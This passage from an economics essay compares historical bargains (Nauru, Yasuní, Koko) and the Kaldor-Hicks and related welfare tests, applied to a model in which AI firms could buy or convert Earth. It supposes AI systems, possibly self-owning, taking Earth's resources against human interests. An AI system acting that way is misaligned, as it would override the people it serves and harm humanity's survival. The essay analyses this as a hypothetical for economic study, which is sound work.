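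Even if the firms kept paying for Earth, the people managing the money could lose it, as happened with Nauru's phosphate revenue. A perpetual payment to humanity would need honest and competent trustees for as long as people lived in artificial habitats, and later generations would suffer most if the trustees failed.

Nauru has since earned much of its income by holding asylum seekers for Australia. In 2025 it began selling citizenship for $105,000 to help pay for moving most of its people inland. Rising seas threaten their homes on the coast, and the higher ground they need is the land that the miners left barren.

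### Yasuní

Ecuador, the poorer party, held the right to drill for oil and asked richer countries to pay it not to. Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, lies partly above three oil fields known together as ITT. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave the fields' 846 million barrels in the ground if other countries contributed $3.6 billion, half the revenue Ecuador would lose, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. This came to about $4.26 a barrel.

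Donors had reason to worry that Ecuador would take the money and drill later. The United Nations Development Programme therefore agreed in August 2010 to run a trust fund, as UNDP's *Ecuador signs historic Yasuni ITT Trust Fund agreement* announced. Larger contributors also received certificates entitling them to a refund if the plan failed, according to the Ecuador Times' *The Government will reimburse Yasuni taxpayers exceeding $ 50,000* (2013), but a refund could not protect the forest.

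By August 2013 the funds had received $13.3 million, or 0.37 per cent of what Correa had asked for. According to Amazon Watch, donors had pledged another $116 million, which would still have left the total below 4 per cent. Correa cancelled the plan, saying "We weren't asking for charity" (PBS 2013).

The buyers could afford the whole sum, which came to less than $4 for each of the more than one billion people in high-income countries. Free riding among governments is one likely explanation for the failure. Germany's development minister, Dirk Niebel, gave another reason when he objected to paying a country for not doing something, since other countries might then ask for the same. Some donors may also have doubted Ecuador's promise, and others may not have valued the forest at $4 per person. The failure fits the theory of joint purchases, but we can't tell from it which reason mattered most.

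Pumping began in 2016. In a referendum in August 2023, about 59 per cent of voters chose to leave the oil in the ground, even though nobody was still offering to pay for leaving it there. This is some evidence against the idea that poor people will always sell, but most voters lived far from the wells and stood to lose little income. In Orellana, the province containing the oil block, a majority voted to keep drilling.

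The Constitutional Court gave the government a year to withdraw. By the deadline in August 2024, the government had shut one of nearly 250 wells and said closing the rest would take several more years. In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to carry out the voters' decision. But oil was still flowing that year, and Ecuadorians still had to get their government to respect the right they had won to keep the forest undisturbed.

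No bargain could include everyone who lived there, because some groups avoid all contact with outsiders. Amazon Watch reported that leaders of the Waorani, an indigenous people of the region, feared that drilling would endanger these groups, who are related to the Waorani. Asking the groups for a price would have required contacting them, which would have done some of the harm that the plan was meant to prevent.

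### Koko and the decision to forbid the trade

Between May 1987 and April 1988, an Italian businessman shipped about 3,500 tonnes of toxic waste to Koko, a small port in Nigeria, and told port officials it was building material. He paid a local man, Sunday Nana, $50 a month to keep it behind his house, according to Down To Earth's *Strange ailments have besieged a town of Nigeria*. Other accounts put the rent at about $100. At $50, Nana earned about 1.4 cents per tonne each month, while proper disposal in Europe could cost hundreds of dollars a tonne.

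The rent was tiny, but it is weak evidence of what a poor person would knowingly accept, because the businessman had lied about the cargo. Nana's neighbours had even less say, and they shared the danger without receiving any of the rent.

Nigerian students in Pisa learned about the dumping and sent Italian press reports to newspapers at home, which began to publish the story on 5 June 1988 (Ladapo, 2013, *The Contribution of Cartoonists to Environmental Debates in Nigeria*). Nigeria recalled its ambassador from Rome and seized an Italian ship, and Italy took the waste back. The government could force the waste's removal when a single landowner could not, but it could not undo any exposure that had already happened. *Lingering death scare* (Down To Earth, 1997) reports that Nana later died of tuberculosis and cancer and that residents still complained of illness in 1997, though neither fact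 proves that the waste was to blame.

Full information might not have protected poor countries either. Also in 1988, Guinea-Bissau considered contracts worth about $600 million to take 15 million tonnes of foreign waste over five years. That was only $40 a tonne, but the total was roughly four times the country's yearly national income. The government withdrew after protests.

Governments then had to decide whether to regulate such sales or forbid them. The Basel Convention of 1989 at first let exporters send hazardous waste to a country if its government had agreed in writing. This resembled a property rule, with the government deciding for everybody. Many African governments thought it too weak, because a government short of money might agree to anything. In 1991 they adopted the Bamako Convention, which bans and criminalizes all imports of hazardous waste into Africa from countries outside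 the treaty. The ban made the right to refuse foreign waste inalienable, at least in law.

Côte d'Ivoire had joined the Bamako Convention, which bans importing hazardous waste into Africa, years before a ship chartered by the trading company Trafigura reached Abidjan in 2006. A Dutch company had quoted about €1,000 a cubic metre to treat the ship's waste. A local contractor charged around $35 a cubic metre and dumped it at sites across the city. About 100,000 people sought medical help, although Trafigura denied that the waste could have made people seriously ill. The ban had taken away the government's power to sell permission to dump waste, but the price difference still gave somebody a reason to break the law.

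### Comparing the bargains

The table separates Nauru before independence from Nauru afterwards, because the power to refuse changed hands.

| Place | Who could refuse | Money | Substitute for what was at stake | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheshire | Each owner, for his own plot | $20 million, paid once | Houses in nearby towns | Most residents left and the plant kept running |
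| Nauru before 1968 | The three governing countries | Half a penny a ton at first | Curtis Island, without sovereignty | Nauruans refused to move and the mining continued |
| Nauru after 1968 | Its own government | About $20,000 a person each year | Imported food and a savings fund | The fund collapsed and the land stayed barren |
| Yasuní | Ecuador's government | $13.3 million of the $3.6 billion requested | Other income for Ecuador, but no other forest for the isolated groups | Drilling began, and voters later rejected it |
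| Koko | In practice, one landowner | About $50 a month | None offered | Italy removed the waste and African states banned the trade |

Poverty probably lowered some of these prices, but none of the cases isolates its effect. In Koko the landlord who accepted the low rent had been lied to, and in Cheshire the pollution had already reduced the value of the homes. Nauru is the best comparison because the same people sold the same mineral before and after they gained control of it. Their experience suggests that the power to refuse matters a great deal even to a poor seller. Yasuní shows that a seller with that power still needs a buyer who will pay.

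The availability of substitutes explains more of these decisions. The Hammonds, a Cheshire family whose daughter had trouble breathing, sold and picked out a house about 15 miles away. Older residents who valued one particular house asked for far more money or refused to sell. The Nauruans turned down a larger island because it could not replace their independence. These choices are broadly what Hanemann's theory would predict, but there are too few of them to estimate the size of the effect.

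Payment was most dependable in Cheshire, where sellers received the money at once and could spend it on a new home. Nauru's wealth had to last for generations, but it didn't. A single payment would be less useful to people in artificial habitats. They would need air and spare parts every year, so even if the firms were honest, they would have to make the money last, as Nauruans had to.

These four cases are famous partly because they are unusual. Officials experienced in environmental buyouts told the Los Angeles Times that they could not think of another company that had taken over an entire town. Less publicized sales may have gone better or worse, so four hand-picked cases cannot show how often such bargains succeed.

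The buyers were also people, or organisations that people ran, and they needed a habitable planet themselves. Italy's government cared about its reputation and its relations with Nigeria, and Australia had to answer to a court it recognised. AI firms might have none of these reasons for restraint.

Finally, everyone who sold or considered selling could still live somewhere else on Earth. Cheshire's sellers could afford new homes because only one small village was moving and the surrounding towns had houses available. If every town were selling at once, no ordinary houses would be left to move to, and people would depend on whatever habitats the buyer had agreed to build.

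## What the Kaldor-Hicks test can and cannot say

When billions of people can't bargain, a government or court may have to decide whether a harmful project goes ahead. Many use cost-benefit analysis, adding up the gains and losses in money and approving the project if the gains are larger. Economists usually justify this with the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change passes if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose, whether or not they actually do. If the test could rank a habitable Earth against a converted one, a court could assign the entitlement on efficiency grounds, regardless of what either side could afford.

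### Why possible compensation seemed enough

The test came out of an argument about the Corn Laws, the British duties on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. According to *Welfare Economics*, an encyclopedia article, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeded the landowners' loss only if everyone affected counted equally in some sense. Lionel Robbins thought economists had no basis for assuming that.

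Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists didn't need the assumption. If bread buyers could compensate the landlords in full and still be better off, that was enough to make the case for repeal. Whether the landlords should actually get the money was, in his words, "a political question" (quoted in Feldman, *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*).

John Hicks took up the idea a few months later in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939). He compared judging an economy to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An economist could ignore them and use his own, which meant imposing his own idea of what was good for society. Or he could average the readings, but he would have to weight them, and Hicks saw no reason to choose one set of weights over another. Possible compensation seemed to avoid the need for weights, because each person's gain or loss was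 measured only against that person's own preferences.

Hicks worried about the losers, and wrote that past reforms had usually gone through without compensation and had left "a roll of victims". He didn't think compensation was always due, but he urged economists to consider every reform together with some way of compensating the losers. The taxes needed for this might reduce production, so he expected many reforms with small gains to fail once economists counted that loss. This procedure is more demanding than the Kaldor-Hicks test.

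Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, object that compensation helps no one unless it is paid. When a buyer pays a dealer for a car, both gain, but if the state takes the car and gives it to the buyer, the dealer loses, even though the buyer could have paid. They quote the philosopher Jules Coleman, who saw no reason why people would consent to a harmful policy "in virtue of its potential to be something other than it is".

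### The tests applied to Earth

In 1939 Kaldor and Hicks proposed much the same test, but economists now attach their names to different versions. A change passes the Kaldor test if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off. It passes the Hicks test if the losers could not profitably bribe the gainers to give it up.

In the two-bargainer model, humans with an income of 10 would accept no less than 44 a year to give up Earth and would pay no more than 8.8 to keep it. Conversion is worth 20 to the firms. It fails the Kaldor test, because a gain of 20 can't cover compensation of 44. It passes the Hicks test, because humans can't persuade the firms to give up 20 by offering 8.8.

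Now suppose the firms have already converted Earth, and somebody proposes to restore it. Assume, unrealistically, that restoration is possible and costs nothing. Humans are now the gainers and the firms the losers.

| Change | Gainers could pay | Losers would need | Kaldor test | Losers could offer to stop it | Gainers would need to give it up | Hicks test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
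| Convert a habitable Earth | 20 | 44 | Fails | 8.8 | 20 | Passes |
| Restore a converted Earth | 8.8 | 20 | Fails | 20 | 44 | Passes |

Neither the Kaldor test nor the Hicks test ranks a habitable Earth against a converted one. Converting Earth and restoring it both fail the Kaldor test, so a government that followed it would keep whichever state already exists. Both changes pass the Hicks test, so a government that followed that test would convert Earth, restore it and convert it again.

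The two tests would agree if the stakes were different. Both would reject conversion and approve restoration if conversion were worth less than 8.8 to the firms, and do the reverse if it were worth more than 44. Between those figures the tests disagree, and this is also the range in which Earth's fate depends on who holds the right. A court therefore could not use efficiency to decide who should hold the right in the cases where its decision mattered.

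Tibor Scitovsky discovered a contradiction of this kind in 1941. As Feldman explains, Scitovsky imagined two people, two goods, and a change that produced more of one good and less of the other. He showed that the Kaldor test could approve both the change and its reversal, which he called an "absurd result". He proposed approving a change only if it passed the test and its reversal failed. Under that rule, neither a habitable Earth nor a converted one counts as better in the example.

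In 1950 Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter rule, under which one situation is better than another only if it is better for every possible distribution of income. Neither a habitable Earth nor a converted one meets this rule in the model. On a habitable Earth, humans with an income of *y* would sell for 4*y* + 4, which is less than 20 only if *y* is below 4. A habitable Earth is therefore the better starting point for distributions that leave humans a standard of living above 4, and a converted Earth is better for those that leave them less. Humans in the example have 10 if Earth stays habitable and the equivalent of 1.2 if the firms convert it without paying, so the two outcomes are on opposite sides of that threshold.

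Scitovsky's rule can still approve a conversion that kills people. Humans with an income of 3 could offer at most 3 to prevent conversion, and would sell for 16. If conversion is worth 20 to the firms, it passes both the Kaldor test and the Hicks test. But artificial habitats cost 4, so these humans die if the firms don't pay them. The rule approves conversion anyway, because it requires only that the firms could have paid. Samuelson's rule would not approve it, since the ranking would change if humans had more income.

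In 1974, Robin Boadway found another problem, which arises when analysts add up everyone's gains and losses in money. Suppose an economy has 100 apples and 100 loaves. Adam always spends three quarters of his income on apples, and Eve always spends three quarters of hers on bread. A reform raises Adam's share of total income from one quarter to three quarters, which raises the price of apples relative to bread.

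At the new prices, Adam could give up 43 per cent of the economy's total income and still be as well off as before the reform. Eve would need 33 per cent to make up for her loss. The reform seems to create a surplus of 10 per cent, although there are still only 100 apples and 100 loaves. Reversing it seems to create the same surplus again. The surplus isn't real, because if Adam tried to compensate Eve, her spending would change the prices used to measure it.

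The model of Earth avoids this problem by holding prices fixed. A real conversion would change the prices of food, land and energy enormously, so the total would be unreliable even if everyone agreed on how to value each loss. Feldman concludes that compensation tests disappoint anyone who wants logical consistency, and that applied economists have to hope price changes are not too large.

### How the choice of measure disappears in practice

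Government analysts rarely carry out both tests. They usually value harm at what the victims would pay to avoid it. On that basis, conversion costs 8.8 and yields 20, a net benefit of 11.2. If they valued the harm at what humans would accept as compensation, conversion would have a net cost of 24. A minister who saw only the figure of 11.2 could not know that the analyst had made the decision by choosing a measure.

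WTP is a defensible measure because people are less likely to exaggerate when asked what they would pay than when asked what compensation they would accept, and more likely to remember that they have a budget. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, an American government panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow recommended that surveys of environmental damage ask about WTP because it was the conservative choice. The economist Jack Knetsch has argued that taking away something people already have is a loss and should be measured by WTA. The choice makes little difference when the harm is small and what is lost has good substitutes.

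The Kaldor-Hicks test tends to favour the richer party when harms are large. Glick and Lozada give the example of rich drivers and poor pedestrians who both want the right of way at a crossing. Suppose the drivers would end up with the right after costless bargaining, whoever had it at first. If the pedestrians started with it, the drivers would have to buy it from them. But a judge who applies the test can give the drivers the right without making them pay, because they could have bought it.

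*The Lawrence Summers Memo* (1991), a leaked World Bank memo that went out under the name of the Bank's chief economist, takes this reasoning to an extreme. It asks whether the Bank should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. It measures the cost of illness by lost earnings, so pollution costs least where wages are lowest. By this measure, a year of illness costs one-fiftieth as much if the patient earns $500 a year rather than $25,000.

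The memo adds that the first units of pollution probably do less harm than later ones, so thinly populated African countries are "vastly UNDER-polluted". It also claims that demand for clean air rises steeply with income. Its example is that people will worry less about a tiny extra risk of prostate cancer in a country where a fifth of children die before they are five.

People dispute who wrote this and how seriously they meant it. The Harvard Crimson's *Summers Memo Ironic* reports that Summers said he wrote it and was being ironic. Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001) reports that his colleague Lant Pritchett later said he himself had written the passage as an "ironic aside", and that somebody removed the context before leaking it. The Nation's *Larry Summers's Ghosts* reports that a Brazilian minister called the argument "perfectly logical but totally insane".

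The minister conceded too much. EnvJustice's *Lawrence Summers' Principle* (2013) recounts that the economist Joan Martinez-Alier sums up the memo's principle as "the poor sell cheap", but a sale requires a seller who agrees and gets paid. If people in a poor country understood the risk and accepted money for it, they would at least prefer the deal to no deal. Comparing lost earnings requires no such agreement, so a factory could pass that test even if its sick neighbours had never been asked and received nothing.

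The memo's last paragraph is harder to dismiss. It points out that objections based on rights or morality could be used against every Bank proposal for economic liberalisation, which also creates losers. One can accept the parallel and draw the opposite conclusion, that the Bank should have worried more about compensating those losers. Hicks recommended something close to that in 1939.

A similar dispute broke out over the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Its chapter on climate damage, by David Pearce and other economists, drew on studies that valued a death at about $1.5 million in rich countries and about $100,000 in the poorest. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a campaign group in London, led the protests. Critics objected that the figures made one person in a rich country count as much as 15 in a poor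 one. They also argued that WTA was the right measure because rich countries had caused most of the emissions.

Pearce answered that the figures described what people would pay to reduce a risk, not anyone's worth. He was right about what they measured. But analysts could also use them to decide how much rich countries should spend on protecting poor ones, which would make a person's poverty a reason to protect him less. The summary that governments approved said there was no consensus on how to value such deaths or add them up across countries.

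### Weighting money by who receives it

One remedy is to multiply each person's gains and losses by a weight that is larger for poorer people. Hicks rejected weights as arbitrary, but leaving them out amounts to giving every dollar a weight of one. Weights based on well-being require comparing one person's happiness with another's. Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that such comparisons are possible, drawing on Francis Edgeworth's idea of using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as a common unit.

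In the model, human money would have to count about 2.3 times as much as the firms' money for a WTP of 8.8 to match a gain of 20. This isn't an extreme weight. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on assessing regulations, and for the first time offered agencies a formula for weights:

weight = (median income / the person's income)^1.4.

A person with half the median income would get a weight of 2.6, and one with a tenth of it would get 25. If the people who gained from conversion were only 1.8 times as rich as those who lost, human money would count 2.3 times as much under this formula. The revision let agencies use weights but did not require them to. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to withdraw it and restore the 2003 version.

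The economist Arnold Harberger objected in the 1970s that strong weights would justify great waste. With a weight of 25, a project that took $10 from a person on the median income and gave $1 to a very poor one would pass. He wanted governments to choose projects without weights and help the poor in cheaper ways. That is sensible for a road or a dam, where taxes on the gainers can make up for the harm, but it fails for Earth in the example, because taxing away the firms' whole gain of 20 would still leave humans 24 short of adequate compensation.

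Some climate models assume that an extra dollar adds more to well-being in a poor region than in a rich one, but then use weights that cancel this difference. They multiply each region's well-being by a Negishi weight, based on work by the economist Takashi Negishi. The weight is one divided by the well-being that an extra dollar adds in that region, so it is largest for the richest regions, and an extra dollar counts the same everywhere. William Nordhaus and Zili Yang used such weights in their RICE model in 1996.

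Modellers used the weights because, without them, a model's optimal policy would include moving huge sums from rich regions to poor ones whatever happened to the climate. In 2011 the economist Elizabeth Stanton criticised the weights for building in the assumption that the distribution of the world's income should stay as it is.

Negishi weights would not settle what to do with Earth either. Suppose the AI economy is a single being with an income of 1,000 and the same logarithmic utility as humans. Conversion lowers human well-being by ln(10/1.2), or about 2.12, and raises the firms' by ln(1,020/1,000), or about 0.0198.

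| State used to set the weights | Weight on humans | Weight on firms | Weighted human loss | Weighted gain to firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habitable Earth | 10 | 1,000 | 21.2 | 19.8 |
| Converted Earth | 6 | 1,020 | 12.7 | 20.2 |

An analyst who starts from a habitable Earth finds that conversion does more harm than good, but one who starts from a converted Earth finds the reverse, because humans are poorer there and their well-being counts for less.

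### Whose gains count

Cost-benefit analysts use "standing" to mean whose gains and losses count in the total. Who has standing can greatly change the result. In 2017 the first Trump administration began counting only climate damage inside the United States. Together with a higher discount rate, this cut the official cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide from about $50 to between $1 and $7.

An analyst assessing conversion would have to decide whether the firms' gain of 20 benefits anybody. Economists usually count a company's profit because it goes to its owners, who are people. If humans still owned the AI firms, the gain would count for the same reason, and the conflict over conversion would be between rich people and poor people.

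If AI systems owned themselves, felt nothing and spent the 20 on more machines, conversion would make nobody better off. Humans' loss would then outweigh the gain on any measure, since even the lowest measure of that loss, 8.8, is above zero. The earlier finding that both outcomes are Pareto efficient would also no longer hold, because it depends on the firms being worse off, in a way that counts, if conversion stops. Without that, keeping Earth habitable would make humans better off and nobody worse off.

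Bargaining would give the same result even if the buyer had no feelings, because an offer of 20 would be worth just as much to the seller. Humans could therefore lose Earth through bargaining without transaction costs, even though no one benefited.

AI systems might instead have well-being of their own, in which case their number matters. Suppose the AI economy's income is spread evenly over many systems, each with logarithmic utility, and conversion raises every system's income by 2 per cent. Each system gains 0.0198, while each human loses 2.12. Conversion therefore raises total well-being if AI systems outnumber humans by more than 107 to one, which would take nearly 900 billion systems for 8.3 billion humans.

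Firms might be able to create that many AI systems by copying them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could be cheap to reproduce and might each get more well-being than a human from the same resources. If so, weighting money by well-being would not reliably protect poor humans. Anyone who believes that AI systems have feelings but that humans should still keep Earth needs a reason other than total well-being, such as a right that larger numbers cannot override.

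### Whether wealth is worth maximising

Around 1980 Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, argued that courts should maximise wealth, meaning the total monetary value of goods and services. He defended this goal without appealing to happiness. Coase had suggested something similar for radio frequencies. Medema quotes Coase's view that where regulation is necessary, it should aim for the result that a well-functioning market would have reached.

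Posner thought wealth had moral advantages over happiness as a goal. A thief may enjoy what he steals more than its owner did, but getting rich in a market usually requires supplying something others want. He also argued that people implicitly consent to a rule that makes them richer on average, much as someone who buys a losing lottery ticket has consented to the loss.

Posner accepted some harsh consequences of his definition of value. In one of his examples, a poor family cannot afford a scarce growth hormone that would prevent their child from being a dwarf, and a rich family buys it to make a child of normal height a little taller. By his definition, the hormone is more valuable to the rich family. He also accepted that people who cannot earn enough to live on have no claim to resources unless somebody with money cares about them. Most people could be in that position if AI firms owned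 nearly everything and human labour were worth little.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). He imagined Derek, who is poor and ill and would sell a favourite book for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for the book, though he will probably never read it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without paying Derek anything. The transfer raises society's wealth by $1. Dworkin denied that this made society better in any way, even a way outweighed by the injustice to Derek.

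Posner's answer was that his theory would make Amartya buy the book. Courts should imitate the market only where bargaining is too expensive, and these two can make a deal. That answer works for the book, but bargaining among billions of people over Earth is too expensive, so a court following Posner would have to imitate the market. If it asked who would hold the right after costless bargaining, it would find that whichever side started with the right would keep it.

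Dworkin also rejected the argument from consent. People don't consent to a rule merely because they would have agreed to it if asked. Unlike someone who buys a lottery ticket, a person born into a poor humanity did not choose to bet the planet on the value of his labour.

### Many small decisions and one large one

The best case for the Kaldor-Hicks test is practical, because governments make thousands of decisions and compensating every loser would often cost more than the harm. Hicks suggested in 1941 that if a society consistently chose changes whose gains exceeded their losses, almost everyone would probably be better off in the end.

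Suppose a government makes 100 decisions, each equally likely to give a particular citizen a gain of 3 or a loss of 2. A new road may make her street noisier, for example, but she also benefits from roads built near other people's homes. On average she ends up 50 better off, and the chance that she ends up worse off overall is less than 2 per cent. She would be wise to prefer this policy to one that compensated her for every loss but had to abandon most of the projects to do so.

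The argument depends on each citizen having a fair chance of winning. If analysts measure losses by willingness to pay, poor people will lose more often than rich people, because having less money makes their measured losses smaller. A citizen who won only 30 of the 100 decisions would end up 50 worse off. A tax system could correct this if it transferred enough from the regular winners to the regular losers.

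The Kaldor-Hicks test also depends on later gains being able to make up for earlier losses. The Australian Treasury lecture on extinction observes that most of economics is about recoverable mistakes, such as a bad policy that a later government can repeal. The lecture expresses society's welfare as a sum over time, with each period's well-being multiplied by one while humanity exists and by zero after extinction, so no later gain can offset the loss. If humans survived in habitats, they could still benefit from later decisions, but those decisions would have to be worth 44 a year to them to make up for this one.

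Analysts can take some account of irreversibility. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a project cannot be undone and better information is expected, waiting has a value of its own. Suppose there is an even chance that orbital sites will become cheap within two years and cut the value of converting Earth from 20 a year to 3. Even if the analyst values Earth at only 8.8 a year, waiting is worthwhile. Waiting costs 11.2 a year for two years, which has a present value of about 21 at an interest rate of 5 per cent. The even chance of saving 5.8 a year permanently after that is worth about 53.

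But waiting helps only if the news is good. If orbital sites are still expensive after two years and nothing else is likely to change, an analyst who values Earth at 8.8 will approve conversion, while one who values it at 44 will reject it.
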